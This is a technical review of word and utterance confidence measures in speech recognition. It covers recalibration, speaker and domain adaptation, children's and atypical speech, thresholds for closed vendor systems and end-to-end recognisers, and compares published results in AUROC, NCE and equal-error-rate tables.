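| Corpus | Measure | AUROC | NCE | Mistagged |
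|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | Every word tagged correct | – | – | 11.99% |
| LibriSpeech | Word posterior | 85.3% | −0.74 | 10.71% |
| LibriSpeech | Conditional random field | 89.6% | 0.36 | 9.29% |
| LibriSpeech | Combined recurrent networks | 91.5% | 0.41 | 8.65% |
| poliMedia | Every word tagged correct | – | – | 10.90% |
| poliMedia | Word posterior | 83.6% | −0.57 | 9.67% |
| poliMedia | Conditional random field | 90.0% | 0.40 | 7.69% |
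| poliMedia | Combined recurrent networks | 92.1% | 0.45 | 6.75% |

The learned measures clearly outperform even a pooled posterior. On both corpora, the conditional random field accounts for more than two thirds of the drop in mistagged words, so better network designs can explain less than a third.

Del-Agua and colleagues' posterior may have been weaker than it needed to be. It reduced the number of wrong tags by about 11% relative to the baseline, while the Aachen group's posteriors reduced it by 19% to 35% on their own corpora. Differences in base rate make these figures hard to compare. However, the Aachen group tuned its scaling factors for the confidence task, whereas Del-Agua and colleagues took theirs from decoding, so careful tuning would probably have narrowed the gap. LibriSpeech's labelled training set is also much larger than those in the early studies, with 9.4 million words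 compared with about 20,500 in the largest of the three 1997 studies.

The recogniser and the classifier trained on the same recordings, where the recogniser's word error rate was only 4.7%, compared with 13.5% on the test set. The classifier still achieved an NCE of 0.41 there, which is encouraging for learned measures because it had trained on output with far fewer errors.

### How much of the improvement is recalibration

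The jump in NCE from −0.74 to 0.41 makes the posterior look worse than it is, since nobody had recalibrated it. Two studies from Cambridge University recalibrated the posteriors first. In *Confidence Estimation and Deletion Prediction Using Bidirectional Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ragni, Li and colleagues (2018) recalibrated confusion network posteriors with a decision tree, then fed them and a few other features to a recurrent network. Their data were telephone conversations in three languages.

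| Language | NCE: raw / tree / network | AUROC: raw / tree / network |
|---|---|---|
| Georgian | −0.376 / 0.256 / 0.282 | 0.831 / 0.831 / 0.847 |
| Tagalog | −0.428 / 0.219 / 0.249 | 0.810 / 0.810 / 0.825 |
| Swahili | −0.297 / 0.372 / 0.392 | 0.832 / 0.832 / 0.846 |

The decision tree accounts for about 96% of the rise in NCE in every language. It does not change the ranking, and the network adds about 1.5 points of AUROC. This is much less than the 6.2 points on LibriSpeech, perhaps because the Cambridge network was trained on only about ten hours of speech per language and used fewer kinds of feature.

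The other study found a case where the network makes a very large difference. Li, Ness and colleagues (2018), in *Bi-Directional Lattice Recurrent Neural Networks for Confidence Estimation*, scored every word in the lattice, including those left out of the transcript, because applications such as searching recordings can use the alternatives. Their network works through the lattice from both ends, much like the forward-backward algorithm, but passes a vector along each edge instead of a single number. Where several edges meet, it takes a weighted average of their vectors.

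On Georgian telephone calls, the raw posteriors of individual edges had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.225, slightly below the 0.247 expected from random guessing. The decision tree couldn't change that, but the lattice network raised it to 0.754. For words in confusion networks, whose posteriors are already pooled, the area started at 0.824 and a similar network raised it only to 0.837. The two sets of words differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the most likely explanation is that shifted copies had split the edge posteriors, as in the "ship" and "sheep" example, and that the lattice network had learned a substitute for pooling.

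### Eight TED speakers

All these results come from material similar to the training data. To test a less familiar setting, Del-Agua and colleagues took the recogniser and confidence networks trained on audiobooks and applied them to TED talks. They chose eight speakers with four talks each. For each speaker, they continued training the networks on three transcribed talks, at a very low learning rate, and tested on the fourth, repeating this until every talk had served as the test.

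Over all eight speakers, adaptation raised AUROC from 88.6% to 89.1% and lowered the share of mistagged words from 12.66% to 12.21%. Tagging every word as correct would have mistagged 17.35%. The relative reduction in mistagged words ranged from 0.2% to 8.2% across speakers. Adaptation corrected about 290 tags across the roughly 65,000 words in the talks, and it required about half an hour of transcribed speech per person. A tenth of that amount brought some improvement for nearly all the speakers.

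Even without adaptation, the networks cut the number of wrong tags by 27% relative to the baseline, almost the same as the 28% on audiobooks. Their AUROC was 2.9 points lower than on audiobooks, a real but limited loss in ranking.

Even the "unadapted" networks benefited from speaker-specific data, because the researchers tuned the tagging threshold for each speaker on the transcribed talks and used that threshold with both versions. They report no NCE for the TED talks, so the effect on calibration is unknown. They also report no result for the plain posterior on those talks, so the experiment can't show whether the learned measure still did better.

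The TED experiment also cannot separate speaker shift from domain shift. The speakers were new, but the material had also changed from audiobooks to lectures, and the talks used for adaptation supplied both the right voice and the right kind of speech. Adapting to talks by other TED speakers would have helped separate the two effects. Earlier work suggests that the voice matters by itself. *ASR Confidence Estimation with Speaker-Adapted Recurrent Neural Networks* (del-Agua, Piqueras and colleagues, 2016) stayed within LibriSpeech and still got its best results with speaker adaptation. According to the 2018 study, adaptation in that earlier work reduced mistagged words by 4.6%, close to the 3.6% on TED talks. *Speaker-adapted confidence measures for speech recognition of video lectures* (Sanchez-Cortina, Andrés Ferrer and colleagues, 2016) also found that adaptation helped a logistic regression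 model on English and Spanish lectures. Knowing the speaker therefore seems to reduce errors by a few percent, much less than the gap between a plain posterior and a good classifier on familiar material.

The nearest evidence for the missing comparison with a posterior involves new corpora and languages as well as new speakers. Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*, trained a feature-based confidence module on English recordings by volunteers. On other recordings from that collection, it had a higher AUROC than the recogniser's own token probabilities, 0.884 against 0.862. On eight other corpora, its AUROC was higher on three and lower on five, one of them by only 0.002. A learned measure clearly can lose its advantage on new corpora, although the change of language explains part of the pattern here, since three of the five lower results were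 on French, Italian and Portuguese.

### Children's speech

Children are a demanding case of speaker shift because recognisers are trained mostly on adult speech. Children's voices, reading mistakes and noisy classrooms all cause errors. In *Utterance-level neural confidence measure for end-to-end children speech recognition*, Liu and Lee (2021) trained a network on five hours of speech from Mandarin-speaking children to predict whether the recogniser had got a whole utterance right.

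They tested each score separately. The recogniser's attention score, which reflects how well the transcript fits the audio, gave an AUROC of 0.848. The two language model scores gave only 0.656 and 0.578, so how plausible a sentence is in Mandarin was a poor guide to whether the child had said it. The recogniser chose its transcript using a weighted sum of these three scores and one other, and that sum gave 0.784. Supplying the sums for the ten best candidates raised the AUROC to 0.890. As in 1997, the most useful evidence was how close the alternatives' scores were to that of the chosen transcript.

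Liu and Lee warn against judging confidence measures by AUROC or equal error rate when a recogniser is badly mismatched to the speech. One reason is that neither metric reflects how often the recogniser makes errors. Liu and Lee's recogniser made at least one error in 41.1% of utterances when children read aloud and in 87.6% when they conversed. If a detector had an equal error rate of 20% in both settings, about 85% of the utterances it accepted would be correct in the read speech, but only about 36% in the conversations.

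More recent work with children often avoids confidence scores and looks for evidence outside the recogniser. Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Transcribing Children's Speech*, accept a transcript only if it exactly matches the text the child was supposed to read. They tested this on two Dutch collections, one of clean recordings and one of noisy recordings of children still learning to read. The best recogniser had a word error rate of 5.54% on the clean recordings and 70.37% on the noisy ones. The share of utterances accepted fell from 42.0% to 18.1%, but at least 98.3% of those accepted were correct in both collections. An inaccurate recogniser is unlikely to produce exactly the expected sentence by accident, so the harder recordings led to fewer accepted transcripts but barely affected their reliability.

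Free conversation has no expected text to check a transcript against. In a companion study, *Utterance-Level Methods for Identifying Reliable ASR-Output for Child Speech* (2026), the group asked GPT-5 whether each transcript contained repetitions or words that didn't fit. For Dutch conversations, 62.1% of the transcripts that passed this check were correct with a standard recogniser, and 88.9% with one fine-tuned on Dutch children's speech. Requiring both recognisers to produce identical text raised this to 97.4% and accepted 40.5% of utterances. For English, the same requirement gave 98.0% but accepted only 21.0%. Agreement between two recognisers was much stronger evidence than plausibility, which was again weak by itself.

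Neither study produces a graded score, so they can't show how well a confidence measure trained on adults would work on children. More direct evidence comes from Rumberg and co-workers, who, according to Lathouwers and colleagues, found in 2023 that plain token probabilities were good at identifying errors in one recogniser's transcripts of children's speech. So the mismatch between adults and children doesn't necessarily ruin a posterior-based measure.

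### Accents, impaired speech and emotion

Recent studies of other groups of speakers cover recognition errors better than confidence scores. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) reports word error rates that often exceed 30% for moderate and 60% for severe dysarthria, a group of disorders that impair control of the speech muscles. Raja, Ganesan and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition*, lowered the average rate from 71% to 32% by adapting a recogniser's speech encoder. *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* (2025) found that a recogniser with a 3.64% error rate on a baseline dataset did noticeably worse on Scottish callers to public services, although the calls also differed in subject, audio quality and style.

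At these error rates, any threshold or calibration fitted to typical speakers would be badly off, even if the scores still ranked correct words above errors. That ranking may also get worse, since *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (2025) summarises earlier research as suggesting that confidence measures become less accurate as recognition gets worse. If so, error warnings would be least reliable for the speakers who need them most.

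Some older evidence suggests that confidence scores at least respond to difficult voices. Gillick and colleagues averaged their scores over each test speaker's words and compared this average with the share of words recognised correctly. The correlation was between 0.82 and 0.89 on all four corpora. The scores were therefore usually lower for speakers whom the recogniser handled badly, though a high correlation doesn't guarantee that they were low enough.

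A recogniser's confidence can also shift from moment to moment for the same speaker. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) found that confidence scores varied with the speaker's emotion, the length of the utterance and the choice of recogniser. Recalibrating one recogniser reduced its overconfidence but also brought the scores of correct and incorrect words closer together.

### Predicting missing words

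Deletions, which get no confidence score, became a serious problem when Ragni and colleagues applied a Swahili recogniser trained on telephone calls to news broadcasts. The word error rate rose from 35.5% to 43.7%, entirely because deletions rose from 8.3% to 19.0% of the words spoken. Substitutions and insertions fell slightly. By these figures, about 71% of the words in the telephone transcripts and 70% in the broadcast transcripts were correct, so someone who checked only the transcribed words would hardly have noticed the change.

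Ragni and colleagues addressed this by giving the recurrent network a second output, which estimates after each word whether the recogniser has skipped something before the next one. A third output estimates whether it skipped something at the start of the utterance. On telephone speech, the AUROC was 0.73 to 0.74 for deletions after a word and 0.64 to 0.75 for deletions at the start, compared with 0.83 to 0.85 for ordinary word confidence. They attribute the lower deletion scores to the small number of examples and the limited features they used. The network also can't distinguish one missing word from several in a row.

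These predictions were weak but had some practical value. The researchers transcribed 500 hours of Swahili radio automatically and used the most confident quarter to train a new broadcast recogniser. Its total error rate was lower than the previous recogniser's, at 42.0%, but its deletion rate was even higher, at 25.5%. When they instead lowered each word's confidence according to the predicted risk of a deletion, the new recogniser's deletion rate was 23.7% and its total error rate was 41.7%.

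## Recalibrating a closed recogniser for a new application

The classifiers described so far use lattices, acoustic scores and other internal details of the recogniser, which companies that buy speech recognition as a service rarely see. Kastanos, Ragni and Gales (2019), in *Confidence Estimation for Black Box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, note that commercial systems typically return only the best word sequence and a few time stamps. Some also return a confidence score for each word, from a measure that the vendor trained on speech from many applications. A developer whose application is unlike that mixture can't retrain the measure. Yu, Li and Deng (2011), in *Calibration of Confidence Measures in Speech Recognition*, asked how far such a developer could improve the scores using only the recognised words, the vendor's scores and some labelled speech from the application.

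### Voicemail and voice commands

Their two main tasks were transcribing voicemail messages and recognising spoken commands. They split the recordings by date, so refitting and testing used speech from different periods. A developer would likewise fit on existing recordings and apply the result to later ones. A random split could have put recordings from the same person or the same day on both sides, which would make any method look better than it is.

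The engine's scores came from a learned measure. Their equal error rates were 33.8% on voicemail and 32.7% on commands, so they contained some information about which words were wrong. As probabilities, however, they were worse than giving every word the average accuracy, with an NCE of −0.264 on voicemail and −0.455 on commands.

A vendor's classifier can therefore lose its calibration completely in a new application. It's less clear that a posterior would have done better, because there are no posterior results for the same recordings, and Del-Agua and colleagues' raw posteriors had even lower NCEs on familiar material.

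### Three models for the same job

Yu and colleagues compared a maximum entropy model, a neural network and a deep belief network. When the only outcomes are right and wrong, an ordinary maximum entropy model is logistic regression, which Gillick and colleagues used in 1997. Fitting it makes each feature's average under the model match its average in the labelled data.

Yu and Deng (2010), in *Semantic Confidence Calibration for Spoken Dialog Applications*, describe a model with distribution constraints, which are meant to match the whole distribution of a feature and not only its average. The model replaces a continuous feature, such as the confidence score, with several weighted copies that cover different parts of its range, so the effect of the score can follow a curve instead of a straight line. For word identity, each common word gets its own feature and all the rare words share one.

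A neural network learns such curves, and interactions between features, in its hidden layers. A deep belief network has several hidden layers. The developer first trains them one at a time without labels, then adjusts them together using the labels. This method was common around 2010, when training all the layers of a deep network from random weights often gave poor results.

### Refitting the score and adding evidence

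Refitting the engine's score alone raised NCE to about 0.1 on both tasks but did not improve the equal error rate. Improving that rate required the word's identity and the scores of neighbouring words.

| Evidence | Voicemail NCE | Voicemail EER | Commands NCE | Commands EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine's score as delivered | −0.264 | 33.8% | −0.455 | 32.7% |
| Engine's score, refitted | about 0.1 | 33.8% | about 0.1 | 32.7% |
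| With word identity and neighbouring scores | – | about 26% | – | about 21% |

The middle row is what one would expect, since an increasing function of a single score leaves the ranking unchanged. Yu and colleagues use the words "yes" and "no" to illustrate why word identity can change it. For a word w with score s, Bayes' rule gives

log [P(right|s, w) / P(wrong|s, w)] = log [p(s|right, w) / p(s|wrong, w)] + log [P(right|w) / P(wrong|w)]

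The last term depends on the word and the application but not on the score. As a made-up example, suppose that in one application 95% of the recognised "yes"es are right but only half of the "no"s, because the engine often mistakes background noise for "no". One "yes" gets a low score that is twice as common among wrong words as among right ones, so its odds of being right fall from 19:1 to 9.5:1, a probability of 0.90. One "no" gets a high score that is three times as common among right words as among wrong ones, so its odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 0.75. The "yes" should rank above the "no" despite its lower score, but no refit that uses only the scores can rank them that way.

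Neighbouring scores probably help because a recogniser that gets one word wrong often misplaces the start of the next, and its language model then predicts that next word from the wrong context. A word with a middling score is therefore more likely to be wrong if the scores on either side are very low than if they are high.

An earlier paper by the same group, Li, Deng and Yu's *Word Confidence Calibration Using A Maximum Entropy Model*, makes it possible to estimate the missing NCE figures. It reports that full recalibration cut the equal error rate by 23% on voicemail and 35% on commands, which matches the table almost exactly, and cut the logarithmic penalty by 39% and 45%. If the test data were the same, the final NCE was roughly 0.23 on voicemail and 0.20 on commands. Refitting the score alone would then account for about three quarters of the rise in NCE on voicemail and more than four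 fifths on commands, but for none of the improvement in ranking. Ragni and colleagues' decision tree accounted for a similarly large share of the rise in NCE on telephone calls.

Word identity is useful mainly in combination with a score. Kastanos and colleagues treated a Georgian telephone recogniser as a closed system and trained a recurrent network on progressively more of its output. With the words alone, NCE was only 0.036. Adding word durations raised it to 0.054, and adding posteriors raised it to 0.277. Recalibrating the posteriors with a decision tree brought it to 0.291, and adding competing words, the letters within words and lattice scores brought it to just 0.300. For a customer negotiating with a vendor, a single posterior per word is therefore far more useful than the full lattice, at least when a trained network combines it with the words.

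Vendors can also use word identity themselves. Huang, Kumar and colleagues added it to the inputs of a recogniser's own confidence classifier in *Predicting speech recognition confidence using deep learning*. The developer still needs to refit, because the share of "no"s that are wrong depends on the application as well as the recogniser.

### How many labelled words it takes

Yu and colleagues also varied the amount of labelled data on the command task. With 2,000 labelled words, the equal error rate fell from the engine's own 32.7% to 30.6%. With 15,000, it fell to 21.2%, a reduction more than five times as large.

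The need for many examples of each word probably explains much of this. In related work, Yu and Deng gave a word its own feature only if it occurred more than 20 times in the training data. To meet that threshold, a word must make up more than 1% of a 2,000-word sample, or more than about 0.13% of a 15,000-word sample. In an application where callers choose among a hundred or so commands, many of the commands would fall between these two limits. Refitting only the score means fitting a single curve, which should take far fewer labels.

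Labelling 15,000 words is a large but feasible job. In Yu and Deng's data, callers giving a date or time used about 2.2 words each. If commands are equally short, somebody would have to listen to nearly 7,000 recordings. The curve covers only one task, and an application with a larger vocabulary, such as voicemail, may well need more labelled words.

### Confidence in words and in meanings

Many applications don't need every word to be right. An automated booking line must fill a few "slots", such as the date and the destination, and a wrong word matters only if it puts the wrong value in a slot. A semantic confidence score estimates the chance that the value is right. Chang (1999), at the speech company Nuance, built such scores by combining the confidence of the words that fill each slot.

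Yu and Deng describe three ways in which different words can give the same meaning. A value can have several wordings, such as "twelve thirty four" and "one thousand two hundred and thirty four". Some recognition errors are harmless, such as writing "November seven" for "November seventh". Some words, such as the "ma'am" in "yes ma'am", contribute nothing to the slot.

The recalibration tests covered two slots, one for ZIP codes and one for dates and times. Callers gave ZIP codes using 11 key words, and nearly any wrong digit makes the whole code wrong. If errors were independent, a recogniser that got 99% of digits right would get about 95% of five-digit codes right, close to the 94.8% in the data. The recogniser got 90.2% of dates and times right. These involved more than 100 key words and many more harmless errors.

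The recalibration model took the engine's semantic score, the three lowest word scores and the identities of those words. Yu and Deng chose the lowest scores because the least certain words largely determine whether the value is right. They tried the model with the engine's word scores, with recalibrated word scores, and with word scores recalibrated on changed labels. Under the changed labels, if a slot's value was right, all its words were labelled as right, including any the recogniser had got wrong.

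| Evidence | ZIP code MSE | ZIP code EER | Date and time MSE | Date and time EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine's semantic score | 0.047 | 39.5% | 0.074 | 18.2% |
| With the engine's word scores | 0.042 | 24.3% | 0.053 | 15.6% |
| With recalibrated word scores | 0.043 | 24.3% | 0.048 | 14.6% |
| With harmless word errors relabelled | 0.044 | 24.8% | 0.046 | 14.0% |

MSE is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 if the value is right and 0 if it is wrong. Using the average accuracy as the score for every ZIP code would give an MSE of about 0.049, so the engine's semantic score was barely better than a constant. Adding the word scores greatly improved the ranking on ZIP codes, but further work on the word scores didn't improve it any more. On dates and times, each step helped. Relabelling should help only where word errors and errors of meaning differ, and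 the table shows this pattern, though the last step lowered the equal error rate by only 0.6 points.

Yu and colleagues later added the rule coverage ratio, which measures how much of the recognised utterance the application's grammar rule matches. If a caller's sentence has nine words and the rule for dates matches only two of them, the match may well be accidental.

### Thresholds that go out of date

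Developers usually write confidence thresholds into the application. In an example from Nuance's *Using confidence scores*, the application accepts an answer that scores above 0.75, asks the caller to confirm one between 0.5 and 0.75, and rejects anything lower. These thresholds suit the recogniser the developer tested. When the vendor replaces it with a better one, the scores can shift, and the application may behave worse.

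Sankar and Kalman (2002), two Nuance researchers, explain in *Automatic confidence score mapping for adapted speech recognition systems* that adapting a recogniser to its task tends to raise its confidence scores overall. The adapted recogniser makes fewer mistakes on phrases the application expects, but if the confidence threshold stays the same, it also rejects fewer of the utterances the application was never meant to handle.

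In *Normalization of ASR confidence classifier scores via confidence mapping*, Kumar, Liu and Gong (2014) studied software that ships with a fixed threshold. The software's developers may lack the data or expertise to choose a new threshold after every update. In the paper's tests, keeping the old thresholds after an update reduced correct acceptances by 21% on average. Mapping the new scores onto the old scale turned that loss into a gain of 1–2%.

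Microsoft's *Automatic speech recognition confidence classifier*, a patent, sets out the mapping in detail. The vendor runs the old and new recognisers on labelled speech and records what share of wrong results each accepts at every threshold. Each new score then becomes the old score with the same false-accept rate. For example, if 5% of wrong results scored above 0.7 before the update and 5% score above 0.8 after it, the mapping turns 0.8 into 0.7. An application with a threshold of 0.7 then lets through as many wrong results as before. A smoother version fits only two numbers, s₀ and s₁:

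artanh(old score) = s₀ + s₁ × artanh(new score)

Both mappings leave the ranking essentially unchanged, so any net gain in correct acceptances has to come from the updated recogniser. The mappings also depend on the vendor's sample of speech, so one that preserves the false-accept rate on average could still fail to preserve it for an application with unusual users or vocabulary.

The same difficulty arises when a program compares scores from several recognisers. Jeon, Jordan and Krishnamoorthy (2019), in *On Modeling ASR Word Confidence*, took nine recognisers that Apple's Siri had used at different times and trained a confidence network for each on the same utterances. They then tried all 502 combinations of two or more recognisers, each time keeping the transcript with the highest average confidence. If the scores were true probabilities, this method could not do worse on average than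 the best single recogniser. With the raw scores, it did worse in 78.1% of the combinations. After each recogniser's scores were calibrated separately, it did better than the best single recogniser in all 502.

Here calibration improved the choice between transcripts even though each recogniser had its own one-dimensional refit. As with "yes" and "no", fitting a separate curve to each group can change how scores from different groups rank against each other. Raw scores occasionally reduced errors more than calibrated ones. One combination of five recognisers had a word error rate of 4.39% with raw scores and 4.63% with calibrated scores, compared with 4.76% for its best member alone.

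Current commercial systems differ just as much. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* compared nine of them on the same English recordings and found the best threshold for each transcript. The average ranged from 0.55 for one system to 0.94 for another. For OpenAI's Whisper, the best threshold had a standard deviation of 0.22 across recordings. Thresholds chosen with knowledge of the right answers still missed roughly half the errors, and roughly half the words they flagged had been transcribed correctly. In a test with 36 people correcting German transcripts, highlighting the doubtful words did not significantly change how many errors they removed.

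Vendors have also tried to avoid relying on a threshold at all. Kumar, Al Bawab and colleagues (2015), in *Confidence-Features and Confidence-Scores for ASR applications in Arbitration and DNN Speaker Adaptation*, sent applications the roughly 20 features used to compute each score. Their test application chose between a transcript made on a phone and one made on a server. Adding the features from both raised its AUROC from 0.927 to 0.950, and the vendor could then update the confidence classifier without disrupting the application. *Sequence-level Confidence Classifier for ASR Utterance Accuracy and Application to Acoustic Models* (2021) instead trains the score to match the accuracy of the whole utterance, including words the recogniser missed, so that a given score should mean the same thing after an update.

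Developers who rent language models now have both problems, limited access and unannounced updates. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that newer closed models increasingly restrict access to token probabilities. Where providers still return these probabilities, they can change without warning. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 model endpoints every hour for more than four months and detected 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models, which users might have expected to stay the same.

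## End-to-end recognisers on unfamiliar material

Unlike customers of a closed system, developers of an end-to-end recogniser can see everything inside it, but they have no rich lattice from which to compute word posteriors. Most rely either on the network's token probabilities or on a small classifier trained on the recogniser's mistakes. The classifier usually does better than the token probabilities on speech like its training data, but on unfamiliar speech its advantage has ranged from very large to none.

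### Why these recognisers lack lattices

A lattice is compact because its paths share edges. In the older design, a word's language model score depends only on the few words before it, so paths with the same recent words can share an edge and its score. A decoder that uses everything written so far gives "sank" different probabilities after "the ship" and "a ship". Paths can then no longer share edges once they differ, so the lattice becomes a tree. For ten uncertain positions with two candidates each, a lattice needs 20 edges and a tree needs 2,046. For thirty positions, a lattice needs 60 and a tree needs about two billion.

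The search therefore keeps only a few branches, between 4 and 32 in most of the studies below. In *Confidence Estimation for Attention-based Sequence-to-sequence Models for Speech Recognition*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2020) note that building a lattice for such a decoder requires a special architecture and some heuristics.

A long list of candidates can partly replace it. *Goodness-of-pronunciation without phoneme time alignment* (2026) built confusion networks from the candidate lists of OpenAI's Whisper. Choosing the best word in each slot consistently gave fewer errors than choosing the best sentence. Word choice kept improving up to 200 branches, the most tested, but decoding with that many branches takes much more computation.

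### What distorts token probabilities

The softmax probability is a posterior-based alternative that requires no extra computation. At each step the decoder computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each result by the total, so that they add up to 1.

However, the token probability covers only one step. It estimates how likely a token is given the audio and the preceding text, which may be wrong. The network was trained mostly on correct text, so nobody knows how well calibrated the probability is after a mistake.

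Jia and Van hamme (2026) point out in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* that the search adds a bias in the other direction. A token ranked r-th at its step can't have a probability above 1/r, because the tokens ranked above it are at least as probable and the probabilities sum to 1. The search sometimes keeps a second-ranked token because the words after it make the whole sentence more probable. That token scores at most 0.5, even if it is right.

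Training choices also affect confidence. Li and colleagues used label smoothing, which trains the network towards less than full certainty. The target for the right token was about 0.8, with the other 0.2 spread over a vocabulary of 16,000 tokens. A network that matched these targets perfectly would give the right token a probability of about 0.8 even when it was unambiguous.

Retraining the recogniser without smoothing raised token-level NCE from −0.195 to 0.106 on clean audiobooks but lowered it from 0.131 to −0.131 on the harder LibriSpeech recordings. The results probably differ because smoothing caps confidence near 0.8, which is much too low when the word error rate is 7.5% but about right when it is 21.6%. Ranking improved on both sets without smoothing, with the area under the precision-recall curve rising from 0.976 to 0.985 on the clean set and from 0.912 to 0.950 on the harder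 one. However, word error rates also rose, to 10.6% and 24.6% respectively.

Adding an external language model had a similar effect. It lowered the word error rate on clean audiobooks from 7.5% to 6.8%, but the NCE of the recalibrated word scores fell from 0.269 to 0.103. Presumably this is because the language model influenced which words the system chose, but the softmax score did not include the language model's scores.

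### A classifier beside the decoder

Li and colleagues proposed a learned measure called a confidence estimation module. For each token, it receives the decoder's internal state, an embedding of the token and a summary of the audio the decoder is attending to. A layer of 256 units and an output unit turn these into a confidence score between 0 and 1. The module adds 0.4% to the recogniser's 184 million parameters. The recogniser stays fixed while the module is trained, so its transcripts don't change.

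The labels come from aligning the output with a reference transcript. If the reference is A B C D and the recogniser outputs A C C D, the labels are 1, 0, 1, 1. Deleted tokens again get no label.

The recogniser has already trained on this audio and makes few mistakes on it, so the module would have few errors to learn from. Li and colleagues created more with SpecAugment, a method that blanks out random stretches of audio. The recogniser had trained with two blanks of up to 40 frames each, and the module trained with ten of up to 50. At 10 milliseconds per frame, this raises the maximum hidden audio per utterance from 0.8 seconds to five. They also labelled the eight best candidates for each utterance, which supplied more errors.

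The module raised the word-level precision-recall area from 0.981 to 0.990 on clean audiobooks and from 0.927 to 0.962 on the harder ones. It still needed recalibration, because its raw NCE on the harder recordings was 0.039, below the 0.139 of softmax. Refitting both raised its NCE to 0.270 and that of softmax to 0.195. The module also outperformed softmax under a mild domain shift, with an NCE of 0.280 against 0.230 on newspaper text read aloud, after a refit based only on audiobooks.

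### Scoring whole utterances

Averaging token scores is a poor way to tell whether a whole utterance is right. If one wrong token in twenty scores 0.1 and the rest score 0.99, the average is about 0.95. A correct utterance whose tokens all score 0.94 would rank lower. The average also ignores missing words.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for End-to-End Speech Recognition*, trained a network to score the utterance directly. It takes similar inputs plus the highest token probabilities at each step, reads the transcript in both directions, and averages its internal vectors before producing one score. Formally it corrects the recogniser's probability for a transcript y:

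P′(y|X) = P(y|X) exp(−E(X, y)) / Z(X)

The network outputs E, which should be low for correct transcripts. Z(X) sums over every possible transcript, which is infeasible to compute because 1,024 tokens can form about 10⁶⁰ sequences of length 20. Training avoids computing Z by treating the problem as classification. The training examples are the reference transcript, labelled correct, and the recogniser's candidates, labelled wrong unless they match the reference. The network's confidence score is 1 / (1 + exp(E)). Heavier masking of the training audio again supplies the errors, and the researchers say the resulting error rate should ideally match that on unseen speech.

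Z is the same for every candidate transcript of one recording, so the network can also rerank candidates without it. Reranking lowered the word error rate on the harder audiobooks from 18.68% to 17.42%. On the same audiobooks, the area under the precision-recall curve for whole utterances was 0.529 with the recogniser's own likelihood, 0.501 with averaged scores from the token-level module, and 0.679 with the new network. The module had improved the scores of individual tokens, but averaging them gave a worse utterance score than the likelihood it was meant to replace.

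### Audiobooks, talks and telephone calls

Li and colleagues then tested both learned measures on much less familiar speech, in the out-of-domain study whose softmax results illustrated the base-rate problem earlier. They trained the recogniser on 57,700 hours of untranscribed audiobooks and 100 hours of transcribed ones, and the learned measures on the same 100 transcribed hours. The test sets were LibriSpeech audiobooks, TED talks and Switchboard telephone calls. The recogniser had a word error rate of 2.7% on clean audiobooks, 9.4% on the talks and 28.3% on the calls.

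The table shows the results for whole utterances, with correct ones as positives. Random guessing gives an area equal to the share of correct utterances.

| Test speech | Area: guessing | Area: softmax | Area: learned | EER: softmax | EER: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, clean | 68.6% | 77.6% | 91.7% | 42.0% | 21.5% |
| Audiobooks, harder | 54.8% | 67.8% | 88.1% | 38.6% | 18.4% |
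| TED talks | 27.9% | 33.6% | 71.2% | 47.7% | 23.2% |
| Telephone calls | 17.3% | 34.9% | 52.3% | 36.6% | 28.4% |

The learned measure ranked utterances better on every set, leading in area by 14 points on clean audiobooks, 38 on the talks and 17 on the calls. The equal error rate is easier to compare across sets because it doesn't depend on the base rate. The learned measure roughly halved it on both kinds of audiobook and on the talks, but cut it by only 23% on the calls. The word-level cut was also smallest on the calls, at 8%, compared with 23% to 24% on the other three sets.

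Li and colleagues conclude that the benefit shrinks as the speech becomes less like the training data. The results fit this conclusion for the calls, which differ in style, vocabulary and audio bandwidth, but not for the talks, where the relative benefit was as large as on audiobooks.

### Better ranking, worse cross-entropy

Calibration gave a less consistent result. The researchers first recalibrated every word-level measure with a piece-wise linear mapping fitted on a development set.

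| Measure | TED NCE | TED ECE | Calls NCE | Calls ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.168 | 6.2% | 0.264 | 6.1% |
| Learned | 0.122 | 3.4% | 0.338 | 1.3% |
| Learned, with target audio and text | 0.347 | 1.9% | 0.469 | 0.8% |

On TED talks, the learned measure had a lower NCE than softmax, even though it had a better ECE and ranked words better. A few overconfident mistakes could produce this. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 words are wrong, and that the measure scores 700 words at 0.999, of which ten are wrong. A calibrated score for those 700 words would be 0.986. The difference adds only 0.9 percentage points to ECE, but it adds about 25 bits to the total cross-entropy. This lowers NCE by 0.05, which is about the size of the gap on TED.

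Li and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but my guess is that the mapping probably fitted the test talks badly at the top of the scale, because a good fit would normally turn better ranking into a higher NCE. This would matter to anyone who uses the scores as probabilities, for example to estimate how many errors remain in a batch of accepted transcripts, but it hardly matters for choosing which words to check first.

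### Learning from untranscribed speech

The remedy in the last row of the table uses audio and text from the new domain. The text doesn't have to match the audio, so it needs no transcripts of the new speech.

The recogniser first transcribes the new audio without masking, and this pseudo-transcription is treated as correct. It then transcribes heavily masked copies of the same audio, and any differences from the pseudo-transcription are labelled as errors in the training data. The researchers mixed one part of this material with nine parts of ordinary audiobook training data. They trained an additional language model on text from the new domain and used its probabilities as extra inputs to the confidence measure, because a word that is odd in an audiobook may be normal in a telephone call.

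Adding both the pseudo-transcriptions and the language model raised NCE on TED talks from 0.122 to 0.347. The utterance-level precision-recall area rose from 71.2% to 75.7% on the talks and from 52.3% to 61.0% on the calls, while performance on audiobooks held up. Most of the improvement in equal error rate on the talks came from the pseudo-transcribed audio. The rate fell from 23.2% to 20.1% with pseudo-transcriptions alone, to 22.0% with the language model alone, and to 19.2% with both.

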